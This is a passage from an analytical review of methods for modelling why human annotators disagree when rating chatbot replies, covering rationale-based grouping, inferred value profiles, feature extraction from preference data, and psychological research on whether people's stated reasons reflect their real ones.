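| ValuePrism, Schwartz version | GPT-4 | Schwartz's ten values | 10 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| DICES | People | Demographic labels | 14 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
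| DIVE | People | Demographic labels | 10 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

MC-STL was also better at predicting ratings that differed from the majority. The score for how closely predictions matched these ratings, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for duties and from 0.58 to 0.68 for DICES.

Majority ratings are a weak baseline for ValuePrism, which averages only 2.31 duties and 1.58 rights per situation, so the "majority" is often one or two ratings. A better baseline is a predictor that has the same number of groups but assigns ratings to them at random. Neither this predictor nor MC-STL without the group penalty is trained to match group averages, so they differ mainly in whether the groups are meaningful. On duties, AUC was 0.77 with the real groups and 0.62 with the random ones. On DICES, it was 0.74 and 0.68. The improvement therefore does not come only from having more parameters.

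These results can't show whether rationales are more useful than demographic labels for grouping, because the two were tested on different ratings. Rationales gained 0.15 over random groups, and labels gained 0.06. Compared with majority ratings, labels gained slightly more (0.10 on DICES, against 0.09 for rationales on duties).

How much any grouping can improve predictions depends on the data. A predictor that sees only the text must make the same prediction for every rating of that text. Good groups can therefore raise the AUC a great deal if most texts have both positive and negative ratings, but only a little if nearly everyone agrees. The scales and the numbers of groups also differ. A fair comparison would need the same people's ratings of the same texts, with both rationales and demographic labels.

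The gain on DICES also fits the earlier finding that labels can identify individuals. Parappan and Henao set aside the first 198 of the 990 conversations for testing, but no annotators. According to *SimBench* (2025), only 173 people rated the conversations, with an average of about 72 responses per question. MC-STL's categories of gender, country, ethnicity, age and education can form 120 combinations, an average of fewer than 1.5 annotators per combination. The labels may have let the predictor identify individual annotators, and the result is no reason to expect the same gain for new ones.

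Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records real people's choices between two chatbot replies, and an earlier project had labelled the pairs with seven broad kinds of value. MC-STL predicted 64% of the choices correctly, compared with 61% for majority ratings. The gain is much smaller than on ValuePrism. The value labels did not come from the choosers' own reasons, so this isn't a direct test of rationales either.

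### When the reason gives away the rating

In the tests with rationales, MC-STL assigned each rating to a group based on its rationale. This risks label leakage, a testing error in which the information used to predict a rating already contains that rating. Annotator A wrote "Family comes first" to explain why she gave the reply a 2. If she had given it a 5, she would have written something else. A predictor that receives her reason therefore has information about her rating that would not be available before she rated the reply.

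The problem is probably worse with GPT-4's rationales. For each situation, GPT-4 wrote a set of considerations and marked whether each one supported or opposed it. If the situation is driving at the maximum speed of the road, a duty to follow traffic laws almost has to fall on a predictable side. Nobody weighed that duty against the pleasure of driving fast and reached a verdict. The "disagreement" in ValuePrism is therefore a list of considerations on both sides, and sorting them by topic will separate many of the supporting ones from the opposing ones.

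Sorting each rationale into one of only three or four groups discards much of its detail, which limits the leak. The version with Schwartz's values is less protected because GPT-4o assigned the values after reading the situation, the stance and the explanation together, and the stance is the rating that MC-STL then had to predict. This version had the highest AUC in the table, 0.89. Ten psychologists judged 95% of a sample of 3,000 assignments to be correct, but a correct assignment can still reveal the rating.

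A comparison with random groups can't rule out leakage, because random groups contain no information about the rating. Groups that leak the rating would beat them, and so would groups that capture a lasting value. A more useful check would be to predict ratings from the groups alone, without the text. If that worked nearly as well as using both, the predictor would be learning little about how values apply to a situation.

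Parappan and Henao also report how much disagreement disappears within groups, measured by entropy, which is zero when all ratings are the same and highest when they are evenly split. Grouping the ratings by rationale removed 85% of the disagreement over duties and 97% over rights. But small groups produce high figures automatically. Suppose a situation has two ratings, one supporting and one opposing. If they fall into different groups, each group contains only one rating, so all the disagreement disappears. Assigning two such ratings at random to three equally likely groups would separate them two times out of three, for an average reduction of 67%. With four groups, the average would be 75%.

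The same effect makes the figures for DICES harder to interpret. Grouping annotators by gender removed only 2% of the disagreement, while grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education together removed 51%. Parappan and Henao take this as evidence that combined identities explain disagreement better than single labels. That may be partly true, but spreading about 72 ratings over 120 possible combinations leaves many annotators alone in their group. Shuffling the labels among the annotators and repeating the calculation would show how much of the 51% is due to these small groups.

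The purpose of the prediction determines whether using the rationale is a mistake. Parappan and Henao suggest that during deployment, users could write down their reasons, choose values from a list or, where ethically permissible, supply demographic information. MC-STL would then predict ratings from the user's perspective. Without such information, the system could make a separate prediction for each perspective that was common in training. A developer might then learn that a reply would probably please people who judge it by autonomy and annoy people who judge it by loyalty.

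These are sensible uses, and the second avoids leakage because it doesn't involve predicting which perspective a particular person will take. But a user who names a value before seeing a reply gives the system less information than an annotator who has already judged it. The reported AUCs therefore probably overstate how well MC-STL would predict that user's rating.

### Why a group of ratings is not a group of people

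MC-STL groups ratings, so the same annotator can belong to the loyalty group for one rating and the autonomy group for the next. Parappan and Henao chose this to avoid assuming that each person has one stable set of values. Yao and colleagues' Re3Culture data suggest that people rank their values differently depending on the topic, and grouping ratings allows for this. It also avoids labelling an annotator as someone who values loyalty because of one comment about her brother.

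The disadvantage is that a group of ratings can't by itself predict what a person will do next. To predict A's rating of a new reply, a researcher needs to know how each group would rate it and how likely A is to judge it by each group's values:

P(positive | text, A) = Σ P(group k | text, A) × P(positive | text, group k).

MC-STL estimates only the second factor. Suppose it gives a new reply a 10% chance of a positive rating from the loyalty group and 90% from the autonomy group. If A has already written a rationale about loyalty, her predicted chance of rating the reply positively is 10%, so guessing that she won't is usually right. If she hasn't written a rationale yet, the researcher may know only that she appeals to loyalty in 60% of such cases and to autonomy in the rest. The predicted chance is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, and the same guess is not much better than a coin toss.

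So the groups could describe past ratings almost perfectly and still be of little help with future ones. Whether they help depends on how consistently people use the same values. ValuePrism can't be used to measure that consistency because it has no annotators to follow from one situation to another.

### Adding reasons that people wrote

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses human-written reasons from the dataset VariErrNLI. Four annotators judged whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They labeled nearly 500 such pairs and wrote a sentence to explain each label.

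The predictor combined the text with a vector and demographic details for each annotator. The researchers then trained a second model to write an explanation in that annotator's style. One version of this explainer received the predictor's probabilities in its prompt, while the other received the predictor's internal vector directly. The researchers report macro-F1 scores (the F1 score averaged over the labels, multiplied by 100) of 92.3 for the first version and 93.9 for the second, compared with 70.5 for the predictor without explanations.

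Sarumi and colleagues conclude that learning to explain ratings substantially improves predictions, but their design makes this hard to believe. In the first version of the explainer, no training signal passed back to the predictor, and in the second, they froze the predictor while training the explainer. In neither version could what the explainer learned have changed the predictor. The baseline score came from the team's earlier work, so the large gain may come from other changes, such as in training or in how probabilities were turned into labels. The right comparison would train and score the same predictor in the same way, with and without the explanations.

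The test was also small, with 199 annotations of 50 pairs, and the researchers didn't check for statistical significance. All four annotators appeared in training, so the results can't show whether reasons help with new people. The generated explanations were only moderately similar in meaning to the real ones, averaging 51.0 for the first version and 53.4 for the second on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. One explanation ended by listing the predictor's probabilities, which no annotator would have written.

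Even a sound gain on this task would reveal little about values. In one pair, the passage attributes most productivity growth to investment in information technology, while the statement attributes it to investment in the financial sector. One annotator explained that these were different sectors. Another agreed but added that one might be part of the other, so their disagreement was about what the words implied.

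Unlike ValuePrism, the dataset includes a second round in which the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Agreement rose substantially after this check, which suggests that some of the original disagreement was error. Researchers could use a similar round to remove errors before grouping ratings by values.

### A test on ratings not yet explained

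A cleaner test would use a person's reasons for some of her ratings to predict her other ratings. Suppose 300 annotators each rate 30 chatbot replies and explain their ratings of the first 20. The researcher removes phrases that merely repeat the verdict, such as "This is a terrible answer", then clusters the explanations without looking at the ratings. She then calculates how often each annotator's reasons fall into each group. Annotator A might appeal to loyalty in 12 of her 20 explanations and to autonomy in three.

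The predictor learns from 200 of the annotators how people with different mixtures of reasons rate the last ten replies. For each of the other 100 annotators, who are held out for testing, it receives the text of a reply and the person's mixture of reasons from the first 20 replies, but no reason for the rating it has to predict. If A objected to refusing her brother a loan, the test might be whether the predictor predicts that she will dislike a reply that advises a woman to miss her sister's wedding for a job interview.

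The researcher should compare these predictions with predictions from the text alone and from the text with demographic labels. She should also shuffle the mixtures of reasons among the annotators, which should remove any gain if the reasons reflect something about the person who gave them. Reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar topics would help, because an annotator who cites loyalty in questions about money may also cite it in questions about weddings but not in questions about work.

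The hardest baseline to beat is a predictor that uses only the annotators' own ratings of the first 20 replies. Someone who often appeals to loyalty has probably also given low ratings to replies that put the individual first, so her ratings may already show what her explanations would add. If this predictor does just as well, the researcher could have skipped asking for reasons.

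## Inferring values from past ratings instead of asking

A researcher can often guess an annotator's values from her past ratings instead of asking her. A language model can do this for thousands of annotators, including people who rated texts years ago and can no longer be reached. This makes inference the main alternative to asking annotators for their reasons.

### How a language model writes a value profile

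A value profile is a short written description of the values that appear to guide one annotator's ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of an annotator's ratings and lists values or beliefs she may hold. It is told that it may speculate and that the beliefs should be general ones that could apply to other situations. The decoder reads this list and a text, then estimates how likely the annotator is to give the text each possible rating.

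The encoder might read that annotator A gave a 2 to the advice to stop lending to a brother, a 1 to a reply that recommends skipping a sister's wedding, and a 5 to a reply about making peace with a parent. It might then write the profile "Puts family obligations above personal convenience". Unlike MC-STL, which sorts ratings by their rationales, this method uses no rationales, so the profile is a guess at what would explain A's ratings.

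The team trained only the decoder, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and left the encoder unchanged, partly to keep the profiles readable. They trained the decoder on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. They also randomly divided each annotator's ratings into some for the encoder to read and others for the decoder to predict. The encoder therefore never sees the ratings being predicted, which avoids the label leakage that weakens tests with rationales.

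The test used new annotators but often reused texts from training. One dataset has only 77 survey questions and another has 990 conversations, so the decoder had already learned how other people answered most of them.

### Usable information

To compare profiles with other descriptions of an annotator, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much each description improves the predictions. The loss for one rating is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the annotator actually chose. Usable information is the fall in the average loss when the decoder knows something about the annotator:

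usable information = average loss with nothing known − average loss with the description.

Suppose the average losses in an invented case are as follows.

| What the decoder knows about the annotator | Average loss | Usable information | Share of what past ratings offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Demographic labels | 0.88 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Value profile | 0.83 | 0.07 | 70% |
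| Past ratings | 0.80 | 0.10 | 100% |

The last row comes from a decoder that reads the annotator's past ratings directly. The profile keeps 70% of the usable information in those ratings (0.07 / 0.10), and demographic labels provide 20% as much. But even the full 0.10 improvement is small. Lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the typical probability of the actual rating from about 41% to about 45%.

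How much information counts as "usable" depends on the model, and a better model might extract more from the same description. To make the comparison fair, the team trained a separate decoder for each kind of description.

### Ratings, then profiles, then demographic labels

The researchers used six datasets but gave most weight to the four with more than 30,000 ratings. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The hate speech data is a sample of the comments Fleisig and colleagues used, and DICES contains the safety ratings of chatbot conversations described earlier. The fourth is ValuePrism, whose ratings GPT-4 wrote. The table shows the usable information in each description. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the three encoders, wrote the profiles.

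| Dataset | Past ratings | Value profile | All demographic labels | Share kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.305 | 0.286 | None recorded | 94% |

Past ratings were the most useful in all four datasets. Profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in those ratings and beat demographic labels everywhere except on OpinionQA. As expected for a political survey, political ideology alone provided 0.091 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex.

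The hate speech result also bears on Fleisig and colleagues' model, which predicted ratings better with demographic and survey answers but may have used them to identify individuals. Sorensen and colleagues gave their decoder 18 such answers, including whether the person had been a target of toxic comments, and tested it on held-out annotators. The gain almost disappeared, much as it did when Orlikowski and colleagues tested labels on new people. This strengthens the suspicion that Fleisig and colleagues' model was identifying individuals, although Sorensen and colleagues used a smaller sample and a different model.

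The 94% for ValuePrism deserves much less weight because the researchers treated each of its values, rights and duties as an annotator. The encoder had to recover something like "honesty" from GPT-4's judgements about honesty, which is far easier than working out what guides a person.

The figure for DICES may also be too high. The encoder read all the ratings set aside for it, which on DICES averaged about 200 per person, while the decoder that read ratings directly received at most 16. A profile could therefore contain information that those 16 ratings lacked. On the three datasets with human annotators, a profile was about as useful as four to eight raw ratings, so a developer who only wants accurate predictions could show the model a few more ratings instead.

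Even past ratings reduced the loss by only 14% to 16% on these three datasets. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from inconsistency that no description could predict. Profile quality also matters. On DICES, predictions based on profiles written by two smaller Gemma models were worse than predictions made with no information about the annotator.

The advantage of a profile is that a person can read and change it. To check that the wording affects predictions sensibly, the researchers showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, for example, the decoder gave "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that put the collective good first, and "moral" 92% with one that stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched the pairs correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing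 would give 50%. These were easy cases, because the researchers picked the profiles whose predictions differed most. The results show that the decoder responds sensibly to the profiles, but not that the profiles describe the annotators accurately.

### Grouping annotators by profile

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort annotators into groups. They started with 100 randomly chosen candidate profiles, and the decoder estimated the probability of each rating for every text under every profile. The researchers could then calculate how badly each profile predicted each annotator's ratings and look for a small set of profiles that together fit all the annotators as well as possible.

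In an invented example, the algorithm has to choose two of three profiles for the annotators who rated the advice about the brother's loan. The numbers are total losses over each person's past ratings, so lower is better.

| Annotator | "Family loyalty" | "Personal autonomy" | "Thorough advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 7 |

If the algorithm keeps loyalty and autonomy and assigns each annotator to the profile that fits better, the total loss is 4 + 3 + 6 + 4 = 17. Loyalty with thorough advice gives 22, and autonomy with thorough advice gives 19, so the algorithm chooses loyalty and autonomy. With 100 candidates and eight groups there are about 186 billion possible sets, too many to try. The algorithm therefore starts with one set and replaces one profile at a time with whichever candidate reduces the total loss most, until no replacement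 reduces it further. A new annotator joins the group whose profile best predicts the ratings she has already given.

The annotators don't need to have rated the same texts, which is useful because many datasets have little overlap. But the example also shows that a group can predict an annotator's ratings even when its name doesn't describe his values. C's ratings are close enough to A's to place him under "Family loyalty", although he only wanted the chatbot to ask how much the brother owed.

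On DICES, two groups kept 60% of the usable information in past ratings. On OpinionQA, two groups kept 51% according to the main text, or 56% according to the detailed results. On hate speech, two groups were slightly worse than no grouping, and eight kept 46%.

The groups on OpinionQA largely matched political ideology, although the encoder had no data on anyone's politics. One group was almost entirely self-described conservatives. On DICES, the groups cut across gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. Two of them predicted ratings better than country, the best single demographic label. The comparison slightly favors the profile groups, because a researcher needs some of a person's ratings to assign her to one, but can assign her to a country before she has rated anything.

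On DICES, four shared profiles predicted ratings better than individual profiles did (0.093 against 0.074). This is odd if the individual profiles capture what is distinctive about each person. It is probably because the algorithm checks every available rating when it chooses a group, while the encoder only infers a general description from the ratings.

Many of the DICES profiles also describe rating habits more than values. The two groups differ mainly in their overall sensitivity to toxicity, with one profile listing "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior". Other profiles describe inconsistent standards or a focus on the last turn of the conversation. A lenient annotator may care about free speech, or may have been skimming. The groups predict ratings well in either case, so their success is better evidence for a few patterns of rating than for a few sets of values.

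### Other sources for the same inference

The encoder predicts ratings from other ratings of the same kind. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a person's annotations of sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT) can help predict the values they see in a text. Five computer science students marked all four in 50 short texts that Dutch citizens had written about energy policy, and also marked which of 20 values each text expressed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then used the SEAT annotations to predict the values that a particular student had marked.

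Without information about the student, the model's average F1 score was 0.217. Adding the student's annotations of the text on all four dimensions raised it to only about 0.24. Adding nine similar texts with the student's annotations raised it to 0.35. The highest score for any student was 0.444, for the one who knew most about value theory. Annotations on a single dimension, such as emotion, brought no improvement on average.

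The students' agreement on which values a text expressed was barely above chance (kappa was 0.014), so a method that could predict their different readings would be useful. But the experiment has no control in which the model receives another student's annotations. If those helped as much, the gain would come from information about the texts and not about the person. Another limitation is that the method predicts which values an annotator sees in someone else's words. These can differ from the annotator's own values, because a student can recognise tradition in a text without caring about it.

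Survey answers are another possible source. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 480 people from 12 countries to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. Fourteen copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each told to act as a sociologist with one specialism, turned these answers into a written portrait of each person. One copy covered demographics, and the others covered topics such as religion, security and migration. A language model then used the portrait to fill in the survey as that person.

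The model's answers were close enough to count as correct 90.8% of the time, and 90.5% of the time when the demographic part was removed. But the portraits summarised the same answers that the model then had to give, so this mostly tests whether the summaries preserved those answers. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that demographics hardly matter once a model knows a person's values.

A harder test removed everything about one topic and had the model infer those answers from the rest. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, still above the 52.1% from an earlier method that lists a person's answers as plain statements. Removing demographics lowered accuracy to 54.8%, so demographic labels still helped a little when the portrait contained nothing directly about the topic, which is when a researcher would most want a substitute for them. The portraits also revealed little about age and education.

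These portraits start from people's answers to questions about themselves, so they fall somewhere between asking people about their values and inferring them. But they concern general attitudes, and nobody in the study rated a chatbot's replies.

### Finding the patterns in a whole dataset

A developer may care more about what a dataset's annotators reward as a group than about any one person's preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extract readable features from choices between two replies. They turn each reply into a vector and subtract one from the other to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites its input as a combination of a few features, then describes each difference with about four of 32 features.

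At this point the features are only numbers, so a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers check each description against other pairs and discard it if it doesn't fit. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

Across the datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that offers no explanation. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, a refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. When the researchers reversed 1,000 of these choices against refusals before training a reward model, the model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

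The method can also show where annotators differ. In Community Alignment, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference from up to 16 conversations per person improved predictions for their other conversations by only about 1%, but a developer can safely adapt a chatbot to a preference for paragraphs without also adapting it to someone's politics.

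Inferring values from choices can mislead. In the same dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. The annotators were apparently applying a requirement that replies stay on the subject. An encoder might well infer instead that they don't care about the environment, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model that learned this indifference would make mistakes when users did ask about the environment.

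### What asking could add

Ratings can reveal a person's reason only if it leads them to rate some replies differently from others. If none of the replies that C rates asks the user for facts before giving advice, he may mark them all down for it, but an encoder will have nothing to compare, and he will just look harsh. Movva and colleagues likewise distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure, because its replies differ in the relevant way, from those that its annotators express. A researcher could add replies that do ask for facts, but she would first have to know that this matters to someone, which C could tell her in one sentence.

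Asking could also help to choose between values that predict the same ratings. A's low ratings for refusing a brother and missing a sister's wedding could reflect loyalty to family or a belief that people should keep their commitments. Both values would predict the same ratings for similar replies, but different ratings for a reply to a user who asks whether to break a promise to a friend to help his brother. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values may support the same set of ratings, and that the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily.

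The researcher could also settle the matter without a written reason, by having A rate a reply about the promise and seeing which value fits her rating. This may be cheaper than asking for explanations, and it doesn't depend on A describing herself accurately. But it works only if the researcher has already thought of both values. The researcher could also show A the profile and let her correct it, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest but did not test.

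Results on ValuePrism give a rough idea of how much a correct description could help. The decoder got more usable information from a short description of the actual value behind the judgements (0.358) than from 32 past ratings (0.305) or the inferred profile (0.286). However, GPT-4 wrote each of these judgements to express a single named value. People's ratings have messier causes, and their explanations may be less accurate.

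### Comparisons on the same people

Sorensen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to compare inferred profiles with what people had stated about themselves. The profiles Gemini inferred provided 0.020 of usable information about participants' choices between chatbot replies, compared with 0.006 for self-descriptions and 0.004 and 0.013 for two versions of their stated preferences. The inferred profiles scored highest, but the margins of error were often around 0.005 or more, and the dataset was too small for a reliable ranking. The participants had also described themselves in general terms, without giving reasons for particular ratings.

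Another of the smaller datasets contains the justifications that people in Britain wrote for their political opinions. The researchers trained a decoder to predict these justifications. Value profiles did not significantly improve its predictions, but examples of a person's earlier answers did, which may be partly because they revealed the person's writing style. With only 259 people, the profiles' failure to help is weak evidence, but it leaves open the possibility that a profile can predict what someone chooses without capturing how they would explain it.

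Movva and colleagues checked their features against annotators' written explanations of the same choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one feature on which the two replies differed, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that did not apply to the pair. The features therefore capture many of the differences that people mention, but a match doesn't show that the feature decided the choice. In about 40% of cases, annotators mentioned something that the features missed or described too loosely to match.

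The fullest comparison uses the Dutch energy survey that also supplied the texts for the SEAT experiment. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) draws on data from 1,376 people who each divided 100 points among six policies, of whom 876 explained at least one of their choices. The researchers ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, for each person in three ways: from the points alone, from the explanations alone, and from both.

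To rank a person's values from points alone, the researchers decided which values were relevant to which policies, then added up the points the person had given to each value's policies. The methods that also used written explanations gave the explanation priority when it conflicted with the person's choice. For example, if someone supported a policy linked to both nature and cost but wrote only about cost, the researchers could remove the policy's link to nature for that person. The rankings agreed better with human evaluators' judgements when the researchers resolved such conflicts.

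This supports asking, but the ranking from points was a weak baseline. It treated cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so that value received all 100 points from everyone and no other value could rank above it. The links between values and policies also came from participants' combined explanations, so even the method that used only choices depended on asking. The rankings were compared with other people's judgement of what participants valued, rather than tested on how well they predicted participants' later choices.

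Liscio and colleagues also tried to save effort by asking for clarification first from the people with the biggest gap between the values suggested by their choices and those suggested by their explanations. In a simulation, this worked about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to ask.

None of these studies tests whether annotators' reasons predict their later ratings of AI outputs better than profiles inferred from their earlier ratings do. A direct test would compare how well three profiles of each annotator predict her later ratings: one based on her earlier ratings, one on her reasons for those ratings, and one on both.

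## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

A profile built from an annotator's reasons is only as accurate as those reasons. Annotator A gave a 2 to the advice to stop lending and wrote "Family comes first". But perhaps the chatbot's curt tone put her off, and she thought of family only when she reached the text box. A researcher who coded her rationale as loyalty would expect her to dislike a gently worded refusal, which she might not mind.

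According to this objection, a rationale reveals the value behind a rating only under three conditions, each of which can fail:

1. The annotator knows why she gave the rating.
2. She reports what she knows, without leaving the reason out or dressing it up.
3. She had a settled judgement to explain, and did not make one up because the task required a rating.

### Knowing the cause of a judgement

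Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case against the first condition in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

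Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In several experiments, people who had only heard a description of the situation named the same influences as the participants did. An explanation reached this way can still be correct. If a reply is full of insults and an annotator gives them as her reason for rating it 1, she is probably right, but a stranger would probably give the same reason.

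People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In another of the pair's experiments, students watched an interview with a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. His coldness made those who saw the cold version dislike his accent more, but they tended to think the accent had made them like him less. Similarly, PRISM's participants may have rated a reply's writing highly on the sliders because they liked the reply.

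In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter even when the researchers counted suspicions raised afterwards. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Explanations of the swapped photographs were about as detailed and confident as explanations of real choices, so a researcher could not have told them apart by reading them.

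The experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, but not that they are wrong about the choices they did make. Few people have articulate reasons for finding a face attractive, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) got a similar result with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some of them. When participants discussed their answers, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

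This also makes rationales less useful for catching rating mistakes. An annotator who clicks 1 when she means 5 may reveal the mistake in her explanation, but if she can see the 1 while she writes, she may defend it instead. Hiding the rating until she has finished writing would reduce that risk.

### Moral dumbfounding and its critics

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) argued in *Moral Dumbfounding* that people often reach moral judgements without reasons and look for reasons afterwards. They interviewed 30 students about several stories, including one in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. 20% of the students said it was all right. When the others mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both. Many students then admitted they couldn't give a reason but still said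 it was wrong.

The study was small and never appeared in a journal, and later researchers have questioned its interpretation. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that many people didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. That doubt is a reason for their judgement, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it. Others appealed to a rule against incest, which is also a reason. Once the researchers accounted for both groups, hardly anyone was left without a reason. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh and colleagues did find some participants who admitted to having no reason, so the effect probably exists but is less common than Haidt's interviews suggested.

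The dispute suggests that an annotator's stated reason may be her real one even if she can't defend it. If an interviewer told A to assume that the brother would be fine without the money, she might struggle to explain her rating of 2. But she might doubt the assumption, or think that refusing a brother is wrong whether or not he suffers.

### Reports of thoughts and reports of causes

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon replied to the general scepticism by arguing that people can accurately report what they are attending to, for instance by saying their thoughts aloud while solving a problem. Reports given immediately after a short task can also be accurate, because the thoughts are still in memory. But someone asked a question such as "Why did you do that?" may never have attended to the cause, and then has to guess.

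By this account, some rationales deserve more trust than others. Annotator C complained that the chatbot should have asked how much the brother owed. He probably had that thought while reading, so he can report it. A may have reacted immediately to the advice against helping a relative, without any conscious thought about loyalty to report later. If this is typical, annotators should be better at reporting requirements than the values behind a quick reaction, though I know of no experiment on chatbot ratings that tests this.

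Researchers could therefore ask annotators what went through their minds as they read, before asking for a justification. They could also ask annotators to think aloud. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud hardly changed how well people did a task, while instructions to explain themselves did.

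### How explaining changes a judgement

Wilson and Schooler (1991) studied such a change in *Thinking Too Much*. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. On average, the ratings of students who listed no reasons correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who listed reasons. Wilson and Schooler argued that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit.

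Agreement with experts is a poor standard for annotators who are meant to express their own values. But in a 1993 experiment, Wilson and other colleagues found that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. The reasons had apparently led some of them to choose posters they did not end up liking.

Asking for the rating before the reason, as the Community Alignment project did, prevents writing the reason from influencing that rating, but it doesn't protect later ratings. An annotator who expects to justify every choice may start to choose the replies that are easiest to defend.

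Explaining a judgement can also improve it. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then to highlight passages, link them to aspects of their identity and explain the connection. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", but while explaining her rating she noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English. Her explanation gave a good reason for a lower rating than the one recorded.

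The study had no comparison group that reread the advertisements without explaining their ratings, so rereading alone might have led to the same discovery. Either way, a researcher who pairs the annotator's first rating with her later reason will misinterpret both. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting annotators revise a rating after explaining it and keeping both versions.

### What annotators leave out

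Even an annotator who knows her reason may not report it if it is embarrassing. If a reply in a regional dialect struck her as uneducated, she may write that it was unclear. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, found that people admit to more sensitive behaviour, such as drug use, when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks. Annotators usually type their answers alone, which should make them more candid, but they also know that whoever reads the answers decides whether to pay them.

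In Arzberger and colleagues' follow-up interviews, one worker said she was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was sure that the recruitment platform would not pass it on. The researchers also report that some workers engaged "performatively". The study's design may have encouraged this, because workers described how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives before they rated anything. A worker who then explained a rating by her gender may have been giving the researchers what they seemed to want.

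Annotators leave out other reasons because they take effort to write. The task took an average of 32 minutes for two short texts, and one man's entire explanation of a passage was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as choosing not to put in more effort, but we can't tell from a single word whether he was tired, uncomfortable or confused.

Annotators may also leave out a reason because it seems too obvious. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" in the skincare advertisement and noted only that the advertisement used it, so nobody could tell whether she approved. Another didn't write that it was good for an employer to consider women's input, and explained in an interview that anyone could see that it was. If this is common, rationales will underrepresent the values that annotators consider beyond dispute, which may be the ones they hold most firmly.

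Skill in writing also matters, because a coder may find a value in a precise sentence but not in a vague one that makes the same objection. The researcher can also misread a clear answer. Arzberger and colleagues describe a worker who criticised the skincare advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but labelled her comment "gender". They treat this as a mismatch, but she also wrote in the same comment that gender norms push ideals of perfection, so her label made sense.

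### Stable explanations and stable values

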